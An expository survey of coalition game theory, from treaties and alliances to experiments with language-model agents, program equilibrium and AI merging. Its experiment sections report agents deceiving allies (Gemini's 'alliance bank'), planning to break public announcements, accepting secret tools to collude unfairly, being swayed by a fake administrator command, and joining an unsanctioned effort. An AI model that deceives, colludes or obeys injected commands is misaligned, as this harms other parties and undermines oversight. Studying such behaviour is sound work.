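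The commitments that parties can make also matter. In *Coalitions*, Humphreys (2008) notes that models of government formation often assume that parties can commit to bargaining with only some of the others. If B and C can commit this way, A has no chance to outbid either of them. If they can't, A can offer C more than 27%, and the bidding of the majority game may start again. Humphreys finds that researchers rarely defend this assumption, although it affects the predictions, and that empirical studies largely ignore differences in which commitments can be enforced.

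### Treaties that countries can leave

Environmental treaties have externalities, because a country that reduces its pollution also benefits countries that don't. No authority can force a country to sign, so economists ask whether a treaty can survive without enforcement. A treaty is *internally stable* if no member gains by leaving and *externally stable* if no outsider gains by joining.

Suppose there are ten identical countries. Each unit of pollution a country cuts is worth 1 to every country, and cutting q units costs it q²/2. A country that considers only itself cuts 1 unit. Treaty members consider the benefit to all members, so each member of a three-country treaty cuts 3 units.

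| Treaty members | Total cut | Payoff of each member | Payoff of each outsider |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | – | 9.5 |
| 2 | 12 | 10 | 11.5 |
| 3 | 16 | 11.5 | 15.5 |
| 4 | 22 | 14 | 21.5 |
| 5 | 30 | 17.5 | 29.5 |
| 6 | 40 | 22 | 39.5 |
| 7 | 52 | 27.5 | 51.5 |
| 8 | 66 | 34 | 65.5 |
| 9 | 82 | 41.5 | 81.5 |
| 10 | 100 | 50 | – |

To test internal stability, we compare a member's payoff with an outsider's payoff one row up. A member of a treaty of four gets 14 but would get 15.5 by leaving, so the treaty shrinks. Only treaties of two or three are both internally and externally stable, and they achieve very little of the possible reduction.

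In the early 1990s, Scott Barrett, and separately Carlo Carraro and Domenico Siniscalco, found that a treaty typically attracts only two or three countries unless it offers additional incentives, according to *Formation of international environmental agreements and payoff allocation* (Grabisch, Parilina and colleagues, 2026). Barrett also found that many countries may sign a self-enforcing treaty when full cooperation would gain little over no cooperation. Yulia Pavlova and Aart de Zeeuw later modelled countries that differ from one another and found that larger treaties could be stable, but only with members that contribute little to reducing emissions.

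Parkash Chander and Henry Tulkens reached the opposite conclusion in the 1990s, that a treaty of all countries can be stable. They differ from Barrett in what they assume happens after a country leaves. Barrett assumes that the other nine keep their treaty, so the country that leaves gets 81.5 instead of 50. Chander and Tulkens use the gamma assumption, under which each of the other nine then acts alone. The country that leaves gets only 9.5, so it does better by staying. Countries can't gain by leaving as a group either, since even a group of nine would get only 41.5 each.

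Both assumptions are extreme. If one country leaves a treaty, the nine that remain and get 41.5 each are unlikely to dissolve it and get 9.5 each. But they may not all stay either, because each could gain by leaving too. In 2006, Effrosyni Diamantoudi and Eftichios Sartzetakis therefore proposed assuming that countries foresee how many others will leave.

In the example, suppose countries can leave one at a time and stay if leaving brings no gain. If one country leaves the full treaty, another will follow, since it gets 41.5 by staying in the treaty of nine and 65.5 by leaving. The departures stop at eight members, because if another country left, others would follow until only five remained, and that country would get 29.5 instead of 34. The full treaty still fails, but the treaty of eight cuts 66 units of pollution, about four times as much as a treaty of three.

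### A treaty with exit costs

Grabisch and colleagues (October 2026) model a treaty that grows or shrinks by one country at a time. Countries join or leave if doing so immediately raises their own payoff, and those with more to gain are more likely to move next. In their example, pollution harms countries 1, 2 and 3 but not country 4. Without exit costs, the process always ends with a treaty between two of the three vulnerable countries. Total emissions are then 8% lower than without a treaty, whereas a treaty of all four would reduce them by 28%.

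Country 4 gets 3.076 in the full treaty, before any payments between countries, and 4.5 outside it. A penalty of at least 1.424 for leaving, such as damage to its reputation, would therefore keep it in, and the other three would stay too. With a penalty of 1, country 4 would leave the full treaty, but the other three would remain together and emissions would be 21% lower than without a treaty.

Even with the exit cost, country 4 never wants to join a treaty that others have started, so the full treaty can form only if country 4 goes first and the others join it. The probability of this is 19%. In the other 81% of cases, the process still ends with a pair.

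Country 4 also has a good reason not to go first, because its payoff falls each time another country joins, and by then exit costs are too high for it to leave. Grabisch and colleagues address this by dividing the full treaty's total payoff so that country 4 gets 4.5 on average, as much as it would alone, while the others gain. They conclude that farsighted countries should choose this path. But country 4 only breaks even, and it must trust the others to pay it once it is locked in. In practice, exit costs also aren't always high enough to keep countries in a treaty. Canada left the Kyoto Protocol, and the United States left the Paris Agreement.

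### Alliances among players who can fight

Peace can have the same free-rider problem as clean air. *Cooperation in a State of Anarchy* (Muthoo, 2020) studies three players who first form coalitions, then decide how much to produce, and finally decide whether to fight over what others have produced. Members of a coalition don't attack each other. Those who fight over a player's output share it according to their fighting skills. Fighting destroys nothing, but output is lost because people work less if others are likely to take what they produce.

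Suppose the three are equally good fighters, and each can produce 12 by working, which is worth the effort only if they keep more than 5. Someone who must share with one attacker keeps 6 and still works, but someone with two attackers would keep only 4, so they don't work.

| Coalitions | Payoff of each ally | Payoff of each player alone | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 7 | – | 21 |
| Two allies and one outsider | 1 | 12 | 14 |
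| None | – | 0 | 0 |

The outsider takes 6 from each ally without working. The two allies put up with this because they would get nothing if they separated. A player who leaves the alliance of three can therefore expect 12 instead of 7, so the alliance breaks up even though peace among all three produces the most. Payments between allies can't prevent this, because each player would need 12 to stay, or 36 in total, and they have only 21. Muthoo proves that an alliance of three identical players breaks up whenever two allies prefer to stay together and an outsider gets more than a member of the full alliance. Otherwise, all three make peace.

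Muthoo uses Ray and Vohra's equilibrium binding agreements, so a player who has left can't rejoin, and allies can't break their promise not to attack each other. If they could break it after the work was done, each would expect two attackers, so nobody would work and an alliance would be worth nothing.

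## What AI agents do when they can form coalitions

Researchers can test coalition theory more directly on AI agents than on countries or political parties, because they can set the payoffs, record every message and repeat a game hundreds of times. But agents can act together without having agreed on anything. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined one unsanctioned effort. Joint action alone doesn't show that the agents bargained over how to divide the gains.

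The experiments use two kinds of agents, and results for one kind may not hold for the other. A *reinforcement learner* starts by acting more or less at random and gradually does more of whatever earns a reward, so it has to discover alliances by playing. A *language model* has learned from a large amount of text, much of it about people making and breaking alliances, and researchers usually just describe the game to it in a written prompt.

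### Learners that couldn't start an alliance

By 2020, reinforcement learning had produced very strong play in two-player games such as Go, where neither player needs a partner. In *Learning to Resolve Alliance Dilemmas in Many-Player Zero-Sum Games*, Hughes, Anthony and colleagues (2020) studied three-player games with a fixed total payoff, in which two players can gain by joining forces against the third.

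In one of their games, each of three players chooses A or B. If only two players choose the same, they share 1 and the third gets nothing. If all three choose the same, each gets 1/3. Suppose player 3 always chooses A. The table shows the payoffs to players 1 and 2, in that order.

| | Player 2 chooses A | Player 2 chooses B |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 chooses A | 1/3, 1/3 | 1/2, 0 |
| Player 1 chooses B | 0, 1/2 | 1/2, 1/2 |

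If both choose B, they get 1/2 each and player 3 gets nothing. But B is risky because it gives a player something only if the partner also chooses it, while A never gives less than B. Learners that adjusted their choices gradually always ended up choosing A, unless they started at the best solution.

Hughes and colleagues define an *alliance dilemma* as a situation where two players would gain by cooperating against the others, but fear or greed gives each a reason not to. They found one in 54% of 1,000 randomly sampled symmetric games with three players and two actions. They counted a game if any of 11 fixed strategies for the third player created a dilemma, so players might face one less often than the 54% suggests.

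They also designed a longer game called Gifting. Three players start with five chips each, of their own colour. On each turn, a player must give one of these chips to another player or discard it. When the original chips are gone, whoever has received the most wins 1, and players who tie for first share it. Two players who swap chips can take the whole 1 between them, and a player alone can guarantee nothing, so Gifting has the same characteristic function as the majority game.

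Three independent learners soon stopped giving chips away, and all three tied with 1/3 each. Giving a chip helps a rival, and it benefits the giver only if the rival gives one back, which a player acting at random has no reason to do. Hughes and colleagues then replaced one learner with a program that copied whatever the first learner did. With its gifts returned, the first learner began giving chips, and the two tied for first place. Independent learners couldn't start an alliance, though a learner could maintain one with a partner that reliably returned its gifts.

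### What contracts changed

Hughes and colleagues next let the players sign contracts. At each step, every player could offer a contract that named a partner, an action for that partner and an action for itself. If two players' offers matched, the game made both take the agreed actions. Two learners that could sign contracts consistently tied for first place against one that couldn't.

When all three players could sign contracts, they threw away fewer chips and competed for partners, and their rewards kept fluctuating during training. We would expect this in a game without a core. Each contract covered only one action by each partner, so a player left out could try to win over one of the others at the next step.

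In a second version, players had six steps to keep a promise and lost 1 if they broke it. Learning to use contracts is harder in this version, because players who act at random break many contracts and so learn to sign none. Hughes and colleagues avoided this by often making players without a contract offer a randomly chosen one during training. The learners first agreed to throw chips away and only later to swap them. They formed alliances, but gave fewer chips than when the game enforced every promise.

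These experiments are good evidence that enforcement can solve the trust problem between two partners. They are weaker evidence for larger groups, because every contract had exactly two parties. Hughes and colleagues point out that the number of possible alliances grows exponentially with the number of players.

Later work turned to richer games such as Diplomacy, a board game in which seven powers negotiate in private and then move their armies at the same time. Meta's program Cicero reached human level in 2022 by combining a language model with a planning algorithm. However, it had learned from records of human games, so it didn't have to discover alliances from scratch. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy, Paech and colleagues, 2025) cites a later analysis that attributes Cicero's success mainly to better strategy and less to its communication.

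*Reinforcing Competitive Multi-Agents for Playing 'So Long Sucker'* (2024) trains agents by having them play a four-player game about making and breaking alliances. It uses three versions of a standard method, the deep Q-network, and presents them as a baseline for more advanced methods.

### Language models that choose their teams

*Coalition Formation in LLM Agent Networks* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) applies coalition theory to language models in detail. In the study, six agents sorted themselves into teams to answer questions. Two agents were built on GPT-4, two on Claude 3 Opus and two on Llama 3 70B. Each agent had scores between 0 and 1 for mathematics, facts and logic.

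A team's worth is the average, across subjects, of the best score any member gets, minus a coordination cost of 0.15 × k^1.3 for a team of k agents. The members split this worth equally, so the model is a hedonic game and may have no stable arrangement. Suppose there is only one subject, in which a strong agent scores 1 and a weak one 0.4. Alone they get 0.85 and 0.25, and together they get 0.32 each, so the weak agent gains from teaming up and the strong one loses.

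In the experiment, agents saw the current teams and stated whether they would rather move. One agent moved per round, until no agent wanted to move or 30 rounds had passed. Guo and colleagues then tested whether the final teams were Nash stable, meaning that no agent would rather work alone or join another team. They ran 400 episodes with each of six methods.

| How the agents chose | Stable results | Same preference when asked again |
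|---|---|---|
| At random | 28.3% | – |
| By highest immediate payoff | 52.1% | 71% |
| In reply to a direct question | 41.8% | 64% |
| After reasoning step by step | 58.4% | 74% |
| By majority among several such answers | 62.7% | 79% |
| With Coalition-of-Thought | 73.2% | 86% |

Guo and colleagues' own prompt, *Coalition-of-Thought*, tells the agent to list each team's abilities, look for gaps and overlaps, estimate how well each team would do, consider the effort of coordinating, and then state a preference based on its expected share. Removing the step about gaps and overlaps reduced stability the most, to 65.4%.

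The share of stable results fell from 82.3% with four agents to 57.2% with ten. By model, it was 81.2% when all the agents used Claude and 62.3% when all used Llama. The group that mixed models was less stable than the all-Claude group but answered more questions correctly.

These percentages are weak evidence that the teams were stable, because Guo and colleagues tested stability by asking the agents whether they would rather move. Under the payoff formula, with the published scores, every agent gets a payoff of between 0.51 and 0.57 alone, less than 0.20 in any pair, and even less in a larger team. The only stable arrangement is therefore for everyone to work alone, but the average team had 2.1 members.

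In one episode that Guo and colleagues describe as stable, a GPT-4 agent joined a team of two because it expected the three of them to cover more subjects. By the formula, its payoff fell from 0.57 to 0.04. The agent may have been right about the task, since a team can answer questions that a single member can't. In that case, the formula doesn't describe what the agents were trying to achieve, and the stability rate mainly measures how consistently they answered.

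### The assumptions behind the guarantees

Guo and colleagues prove that a stable arrangement exists, and that a series of single moves reaches it, under four conditions:

- Any two teams that an agent could belong to give it either the same payoff or payoffs at least δ apart.
- Agents always recognise the better of two teams if the difference is more than ε, and ε is less than δ/2.
- Every move that benefits the agent that makes it also raises the total worth of all the teams.
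- Replacing a team member with an agent at least as good in every subject never lowers the team's worth.

They report that δ is about 0.08 and that ε is between 0.14 and 0.22 for the three models, so, as they acknowledge, the theorem doesn't cover their own agents. The true gap also seems to be much smaller than 0.08. The first GPT-4 agent would get 0.182 in a pair with the other GPT-4 agent and 0.185 with the first Claude agent, a difference of about 0.003.

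A second theorem gives a minimum probability of stability that depends on how consistently agents answer. Guo and colleagues assume five close decisions, with 86% consistency, and ten easy ones, with 98%. They also estimate that consistent agents reach a stable arrangement 90% of the time. The minimum is then

0.86⁵ × 0.98¹⁰ × 0.90 ≈ 0.35.

The observed 73.2% is well above this minimum, but the comparison is a weak test. The 90% used to calculate the minimum comes from the experiment itself. The theory alone guarantees only 38% for that factor, which would lower the minimum to about 14%. The calculation also assumes that an agent's answers are independent of one another.

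The design leaves out much of what makes coalition formation difficult. Agents can't negotiate over shares, and the stability test considers only moves by one agent at a time, so a result can count as stable even if two agents would both gain by leaving together. All the models date from 2024. Guo and colleagues expect newer ones to be more consistent and therefore more stable, but they haven't tested this.

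Briman, Shapiro and Talmon (2025), in *AI-Generated Compromises for Coalition Formation*, come closer to majority rule, but they use the language model as a mediator, not a player. The model suggests a compromise to two coalitions, whose members vote on whether they prefer it to their current position. A new coalition can then form around the compromise, and the simulation ends once a coalition has a majority. The agents choose a common position, so they have no money to divide.

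### Groups or similar habits?

Mori and Johnson (2026), in *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, report that "tribes" emerge among language-model agents that share a limited resource, such as electricity. In each round, three or four agents each decide whether to request one unit. The system overloads if they request more than it can supply. An agent gains 1 if it requests a unit and the system doesn't overload, or if it holds back and the system does. Otherwise it loses 1. The agents can't communicate and don't know that the others are language models.

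With four agents and two units, larger models overloaded the system in 72.5% of rounds and smaller models in 53.8%. If each agent had decided by tossing a coin, the rate would have been 31.25%.

This is a demanding standard, because the agents' task was to maximise their own payoffs, not to prevent overload. If each of the four agents made a request with a probability of about 65%, at which requesting and not requesting have the same expected payoff, they would overload the system about 57% of the time. The smaller models overloaded it at close to this rate, and the larger ones did so more often. Mori and Johnson caution that the runs also differed in other ways, such as the personalities the prompts gave the agents.

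Those personalities had a very large effect. In runs with three agents and one unit, all three had the same personality:

| Agents | Rounds with an overload |
|---|---|
| Each makes a request with probability 1/3 (calculated) | 25.9% |
| Cautious | 25% |
| Contrarian | 70% |
| Trend-following | 81% |
| Optimistic | 89% |

Mori and Johnson identified the tribes by pooling 154 agents from 43 runs and using an algorithm to sort them into three clusters by behaviour.

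| Tribe | Share of agents | Average share of rounds with a request |
|---|---|---|
| Opportunistic | 48.1% | 85% |
| Aggressive | 27.3% | 59% |
| Conservative | 24.7% | 20% |

These are clusters of similar behaviour, not coalitions. An agent played with at most three others, so it never met most members of its tribe. Members could not make agreements and had no joint earnings to share. The similarity comes partly from the prompts, since 73% of the agents with an optimistic personality ended up in the opportunistic cluster and 58% of the cautious ones in the conservative cluster.

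Two agents in the same run could form a coalition in this game by taking turns, so that both regularly get a unit. Mori and Johnson's measure of how independently the agents acted was close to its maximum in the runs with identical personalities, so it shows no sign of such coordination. They also describe an earlier study by Takata and colleagues that is more relevant to coalitions, because its 20 agents could communicate and formed social groups. Those agents used the resource slightly beyond its capacity.

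### Alliances that have to end

Hausner, Nash, Shapley and Shubik invented the game So Long Sucker in 1950, according to the endgame analysis *So Long Sucker* (2024). Four players start with chips of their own colour, and the last player left wins. Players need allies to survive, but no alliance can last to the end because only one player can win.

A self-published study, *We Made AI Play a 1950s Betrayal Game* (2026), reports 146 games among four language models. The table shows how often each model won.

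| Model | 3 chips each | 5 chips each | 7 chips each |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B | 67% | 40% | 20% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 9% | 40% | 70% |
| Qwen3 32B | 19% | 15% | 0% |
| Kimi K2 | 5% | 5% | 10% |

The shortest games lasted about 17 turns and the longest about 55, so a test with only short games would have ranked the wrong model strongest. Gemini sometimes offered to hold an ally's chips in an "alliance bank", promised to return them later, and then announced that the bank had closed.

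In another 16 games, four copies of Gemini 3 played one another. They never mentioned the bank but proposed taking turns, and each won about a quarter of the games. The study concludes that Gemini cooperates when it expects others to reciprocate. That is possible, but copies of one model may also agree easily because they tend to make the same suggestions. Either way, we can't use a model's games against itself to predict how it will treat its allies.

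The win rates are uncertain. An earlier post about the experiment, *So Long Sucker* (2026), reports that Gemini won 90% of the longest games, but the later study gives 70% without explaining the change. A reader who played against Kimi K2 found that it kept losing track of who had which chips, so some of Gemini's success may come from weak opponents.

In the study, people also played against three AI agents and won 88.4% of 605 completed games. The agents could have joined forces against the person, but 86% of their captures were from other agents, compared with about 67% if they had chosen among their three opponents at random. People completed only about a tenth of the games they opened. Few had been eliminated when they quit, but some may still have quit because they expected to lose, since almost all of them left before any player had been eliminated.

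The study found 107 cases in which a model's private reasoning contradicted its public messages. *When Agents Lie* examines such contradictions more systematically, with three language models in six group games of ten rounds. Agents wrote a private plan, announced what they would do, and then acted. Most broken announcements were planned in advance, including over 90% of them under the conditions with the most deception. How often agents broke their announcements varied with the game and the model. An alliance based only on announcements is therefore not binding, even if every member has publicly accepted it.

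### Diplomacy with and without negotiation

Duffy and colleagues built software that lets language models play Diplomacy without special training. In their main test, each model played France in 20 games against six copies of a small model, Devstral-Small. After each round of negotiation, the players rated one another on a scale from enemy (−2) to ally (2).

Two of the strongest models were OpenAI's o3 and Kimi K2. The other players rated o3 much more favourably than Kimi K2, even when o3 had a large army. Yet the two scored similarly when players could negotiate. Without negotiation, o3 scored 3.1 points more, a difference unlikely to be due to chance.

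Duffy and colleagues suggest that good relations made o3 reluctant to take territory from its allies. If so, the alliances changed how o3 played. But the test doesn't directly measure this reluctance, and negotiation may have helped Kimi K2 in some other way.

Changing the prompt could matter as much as changing the model. Devstral-Small won 3 of 10 games as France with the original instructions and 9 of 10 with instructions to attack constantly. Anyone testing whether a model is a reliable ally would have to use the prompt it will be deployed with.

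The choice of opponents also limits what the results show. In another test, six copies of the model Mistral-Small began as enemies of Turkey, and a different model tried to win them over. Lies and sincere apologies worked much better than appeals to reason, empathy or fairness. A fake administrator's command hidden in a message changed the ratings more than twice as much as the most successful form of persuasion. Other models may be harder to manipulate, and an alliance based on such a trick is little evidence of which coalitions the payoffs favour.

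### Accepting a secret partner

In *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents*, Zeng and Rudzicz (2026) studied whether language models will collude when given the means. In four-player games, they offered one agent a secret tool to share with a partner of its choice. The tool was either a private message channel or a set of strategic hints, and they told the agent that it was unfair to the other players. Ten of the twelve models accepted each tool at least 98% of the time. The other two, Qwen2.5-72B and Claude Sonnet 4.5, always refused.

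An agent can collude only if another agent agrees to. GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-R1 accepted every offer of hints, but they chose Claude as their partner 97% and 95% of the time, respectively, and Claude always refused. Only 3% and 5% of the offers led to a partnership, so a study that measured only acceptance would have greatly overestimated how often either model colludes.

The refusals depended on the wording. When the offer no longer mentioned unfairness, Claude accepted the channel every time and the hints 49% of the time, while Qwen accepted the channel 58% of the time and the hints 90% of the time. Zeng and Rudzicz found the same pattern in four newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5, so it isn't limited to older systems.

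The stated goal also affected some models' choices. Without the instruction to maximise survival and points, GPT-4.1 accepted the hints only 14% of the time but still always accepted the channel. DeepSeek-R1's acceptance fell to 24% for the hints and 68% for the channel. The other ten models answered almost exactly as before.

Zeng and Rudzicz tested the tools with four small models in a card game about bluffing and a game about harvesting apples from a shared orchard. Partners coordinated against the other two players, which led to lasting gaps in their scores. In the card game, the hints told partners not to challenge each other's bluffs, so the results with hints show that agents will follow advice to collude. The private channel is better evidence that agents can work out a plan themselves, because partners wrote their own messages. With either tool, the experimenters fixed the coalition's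 size at two and all players kept their own points, so partners never had to agree on how to divide their gains.

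## Modelling cooperation among many AI agents

The language models in these experiments broke promises, misread their own payoffs and lost track of who held which chips. More capable agents may make fewer mistakes, but a puzzle from 2009 suggests that this won't be enough for them to settle on a coalition.

### Ten agents and a pie

In *Timeless Decision Theory* (2009), a post about problems he couldn't solve, the AI risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky described a puzzle that the economist Robin Hanson had put to him. Ten perfectly rational, selfish agents divide a pie by majority vote, and six of them agree to take 1/6 each. Two of the six then offer the four outsiders 1/8 each and keep 1/4 each for themselves. All six members of the new coalition gain, but this coalition doesn't last either.

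| Deal | Agents 1 to 4 | Agents 5 and 6 | Agents 7 and 8 | Agents 9 and 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1/6 each | 1/6 each | 0 | 0 |
| 5 and 6 join 7, 8, 9 and 10 | 0 | 1/4 each | 1/8 each | 1/8 each |
| 7 and 8 join 1, 2, 3 and 4 | 1/6 each | 0 | 1/6 each | 0 |

Six agents again have 1/6 each, so two of them can leave as before. The core is empty, as in the three-player majority game, so smarter agents would only find the next deal sooner.

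Foresight might make the agents slower to leave a coalition. Agents 5 and 6 gave up shares of 1/6 for shares of 1/4 and ended with nothing, so they might have stayed if they had foreseen this. But ten agents can form 210 different coalitions of six, and foresight gives them no reason to start with one rather than another.

Hanson concluded from the puzzle that if humans and AIs lived under one constitution, the AIs couldn't conspire to change it, because other deals would upset any new constitution. Yudkowsky did not want to rely on this, and he was right. A majority can upset the old constitution as easily as a new one, and once some majority makes its deal irreversible, no other deal can replace it.

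A reader of the post suggested that one agent could stop the bidding by offering five others equal shares, with all six promising not to leave. If anyone left, the rest would stay together and give the empty place to an outsider for slightly more than 1/6. This works if the promise is credible, but nine candidates are competing for five places, so the organiser doesn't need to offer equal shares. Under Baron and Ferejohn's rules, a patient proposer would keep 1/2 and give five partners 1/10 each. Every agent would therefore like to be the organiser, and two agents who each commit to keeping half the pie can't both be in a coalition that gives its other members anything.

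### Programs that read each other's code

AI agents may be able to make more credible promises than people can, because they could show each other the code that determines what they will do. Moshe Tennenholtz formalized this idea in a 2004 paper. Each player submits a program that reads the other players' programs and then chooses an action. The programs form a *program equilibrium* if no player can gain by submitting a different one. Writers on the forum LessWrong had worked out a similar idea without knowing of his paper, according to *AI cooperation is already studied in academia as “program equilibrium”* (2012).

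The standard example is the *prisoner's dilemma*. It has the same structure as the earlier climate negotiation between the United States and China, with "cooperate" for cutting emissions and "defect" for not cutting them. The table lists player 1's payoff first and player 2's second.

| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| Player 1 defects | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

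Suppose both players submit a program that cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own, and otherwise defects. Both programs then cooperate, and each player gets 3. If one player submits a different program, the other player's program defects, and the player who switched gets at most 1. Mutual cooperation is therefore an equilibrium even though the players meet only once.

A program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself is fragile, because one extra space in the other program's text ends cooperation. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) instead describes a program that cooperates if it can prove that the other will cooperate with it. Two such programs cooperate with each other, even though each one's choice depends on the other's. The logician Martin Löb proved the theorem behind this result, which is that if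 we can prove that a statement would be true if it had a proof, then the statement has a proof. Take the statement "both programs cooperate". If it had a proof, both programs would find the proof and cooperate, which would make the statement true. By Löb's theorem, the statement therefore has a proof, so both programs find it and cooperate.

A program can also simulate its opponent and copy what the opponent does. Two such programs would simulate each other forever, so each must sometimes cooperate without running the simulation. If each does so 5% of the time, the chain of simulations ends after 20 programs on average. The AXRP podcast episode *49 - Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (2026) discusses these programs. One drawback it covers is that they also cooperate with a program that always cooperates, even though they could exploit it.

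Under these results, cooperation is a possible outcome but not the only one. In another equilibrium, player 1 always cooperates and player 2 cooperates half the time, which gives them payoffs of 1.5 and 3.5. Each program defects permanently if the other departs from this plan, so neither player can gain by changing programs. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2023) notes that strategies from different equilibria typically don't cooperate with each other. If one developer builds an agent for the equal outcome and another for the unequal outcome, both agents may defect and get 1 each.

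With three players, groups can deviate as well as individuals. *Freaky Fairness*, a LessWrong post by the pseudonymous cousin_it (2009), proposed a program for any number of players who can pay each other. If every player submits a copy, the programs earn the highest possible total and split it according to the Shapley value. If some players submit different programs, the copies limit those players to what they can guarantee themselves as a group. cousin_it believed that no group could gain by submitting different programs.

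In *Freaky unfairness*, benelliott (2011), another pseudonymous writer, gives a counterexample. Three players each nominate someone, possibly themselves, and anyone with at least two nominations wins $300. If all three submit cousin_it's program, they get $100 each. A single player who submits something else gets nothing, because the other two can nominate one of themselves and share the prize. But two players who deviate together can get $150 each.

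This is the same problem as in the majority game, and better programming can't fix it. As cousin_it acknowledged, no set of programs is safe from every group, because in a game without a core some group can always submit programs that give all its members more. When programs can read each other's code, the majority game has infinitely many equilibria from which no single player can gain by deviating, but some group can gain by deviating from each of them.

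### Agents that think alike

Similar agents might cooperate even without inspecting each other's code. *Designing Preferences, Beliefs, and Identities for Artificial Intelligence* (Conitzer, 2019) describes two self-driving cars of the same make meeting on the road. Each would do better by driving aggressively, whatever the other does, but both would do better if both drove defensively than if both drove aggressively. Because they run the same algorithm, each can expect the other to make the same choice. An agent using *functional decision theory* takes this link between their choices into account, while an agent using the more common *causal decision theory* considers only what its own action causes.

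Suppose the ten agents dividing the pie are copies of one program, and each follows *updateless decision theory*, choosing the policy that would be best before it learns which copy it is. A policy of forming coalitions against the others gives each copy at best 1/10 of the pie on average, because all the copies follow it. If bargaining takes any time or resources, they do better by taking equal shares immediately.

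The link even protects the copies against one agent that runs a different program. Suppose this outsider offers five of the nine copies 0.15 each and keeps 0.25. A copy that receives an offer would get more than 0.1 by accepting. But if all the copies had a policy of accepting such offers, each would get only 5/9 × 0.15 on average, or about 0.083, so they refuse. They can do even better by voting together and taking 1/9 each, which leaves the outsider with nothing.

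However, if four agents are copies of one program, three of another and three of a third, any two of these families have at least six of the ten votes. Copies that reason in this way act as one player, so the three families bargain over the pie by majority rule, and the cycle returns with three players instead of ten.

Most agents will also be less similar than copies. In *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* (2023), Anthony Di Giovanni expects smart agents to avoid catastrophic conflict overall, but he finds several arguments of this kind for that view unconvincing. In the discussion of his post, he asks why one agent's decision to demand more than a fair share should imply that its counterpart does the same. A commenter replies that the two decisions may not need to be linked. An agent might read its counterpart's code and see that it will reject a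 high demand, or know from experience that most agents accept only roughly fair offers. This is plausible for two agents with a shared idea of fairness, but it doesn't determine whether a fair coalition in the pie game includes six agents or all ten.

Yudkowsky acknowledged a similar limit in his theory, which could handle cases where other agents respond directly to one's choice or where everyone is in the same position. When many agents are in different positions, each wants its decision to depend on how the others' decisions depend on its own. This creates a regress, and he knew of no general way to stop it.

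Wei Dai, who developed updateless decision theory, wrote in *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* (2023) that he wasn't sure the theory was on the right track. In one of his examples, most agents in a population cooperate with those that reason as they do, a few follow causal decision theory, and nobody knows who is who. Suppose there are two agents of the first kind and one of the second, and two of the three, chosen at random, play the prisoner's dilemma above. If the two similar agents cooperate, each gets 3 against the other and 0 against the causal agent, which defects, for an average of 1.5. They would get only 1 by defecting, so they cooperate. The causal agent gets 4 whenever it plays, so it has no reason to become more like them.

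In the comments on Dai's post, Vanessa Kosoy describes learning agents that start with high demands and gradually lower them. Once a coalition can meet its members' demands, those members fix their strategy while the other agents keep lowering their demands. Two very similar agents reach an efficient result this way in a symmetric game. Kosoy explains that with more than two agents, chance may decide which of several incompatible coalitions forms, and the result can be inefficient even if the agents are identical. In the pie game, ten such agents would all reach a demand of 1/6 at about the same time, and small random differences would determine which six share the pie. *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection* (2019) also treats the choice among equilibria as an unsolved problem for updateless agents.

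### Merging, and on what terms

The most hopeful view is that AIs could avoid the problem by becoming one agent. Dai argues in *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost* (2019) that AIs will probably coordinate much more easily than people, for example by combining their utility functions. Hanson had suggested that the laws robots use to keep the peace among themselves could also protect people. Dai replies that AIs that can merge would not need such laws.

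A commenter on *Freaky Fairness* sets out how two AIs might do this:

1. They exchange proposals for a joint way of making decisions until they agree on one.
2. They build a new AI that follows it, and each monitors the construction.
3. They transfer all their resources to the new AI and shut down.

The last two steps solve the problem of trust, but the AIs do all their bargaining in the first. Combining utility functions means giving each one a weight, and every AI would like a higher weight for its own. With ten AIs, six could also merge without the other four.

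Dai (2008), in *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers*, had already found that two rational AIs may be unwilling to merge into an AI that is rational by the usual definition, but willing to merge into one that isn't. Suppose two AIs have equal claims to something they can't divide, and both would accept a coin toss but neither would give way. An agent that maximises expected utility never strictly prefers a coin toss to both of its possible results. If the two AIs want a successor that insists on the toss, they have to build one that doesn't maximise expected utility.

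Greater bargaining skill may not help either. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* describes the risk that separately developed systems will use different rules to decide which agreements are acceptable. In the earlier game, firms A, B and C could earn 21 together. Suppose A's agent insists on its Shapley value of 5, C's agent insists on its nucleolus share of 11, and B's agent insists on the 7 it gets under both rules. Their demands add up to 23, so they reach no agreement. They could bargain over which rule to use, but A gets more under the Shapley value and C gets more under the nucleolus, so they would face the same kind of dispute again.

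People also learn different standards. The Center on Long-Term Risk cites experiments in which one person proposes how to divide a sum and the other can reject the offer, leaving both with nothing. Across fifteen small-scale societies, average offers ranged from 25% to 57% of the sum. AI agents that learn in different environments could differ similarly.

### What changes when the players are AI agents

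Coalition games usually assume a fixed set of players, but a program can copy itself, and one agent can pose as several. In the pie game, an agent that registers nine extra identities has 10 of the 19 votes and can take the whole pie. Makoto Yokoo, Vincent Conitzer and colleagues showed in 2005 that the core, the Shapley value and the nucleolus are all vulnerable to false names. Suppose two agents must both take part to earn 12, so each has a Shapley value of 6. If one of them can register its two skills as separate agents, all three names are necessary and each receives 4, so the agent with two names gets 8. A modeller therefore has to specify who checks identities, and whether payments go to names, programs or owners.

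Conitzer points out that even when no one fakes an identity, what counts as a single agent is partly a design choice. Cars of the same make may share data and software updates, which makes them look like one system, but each owner expects her own car to put her safety first. Designers can draw the boundary between agents in different places for different purposes. For example, the cars could share all their data but make selfish decisions, or they could make altruistic decisions but limit the data they share.

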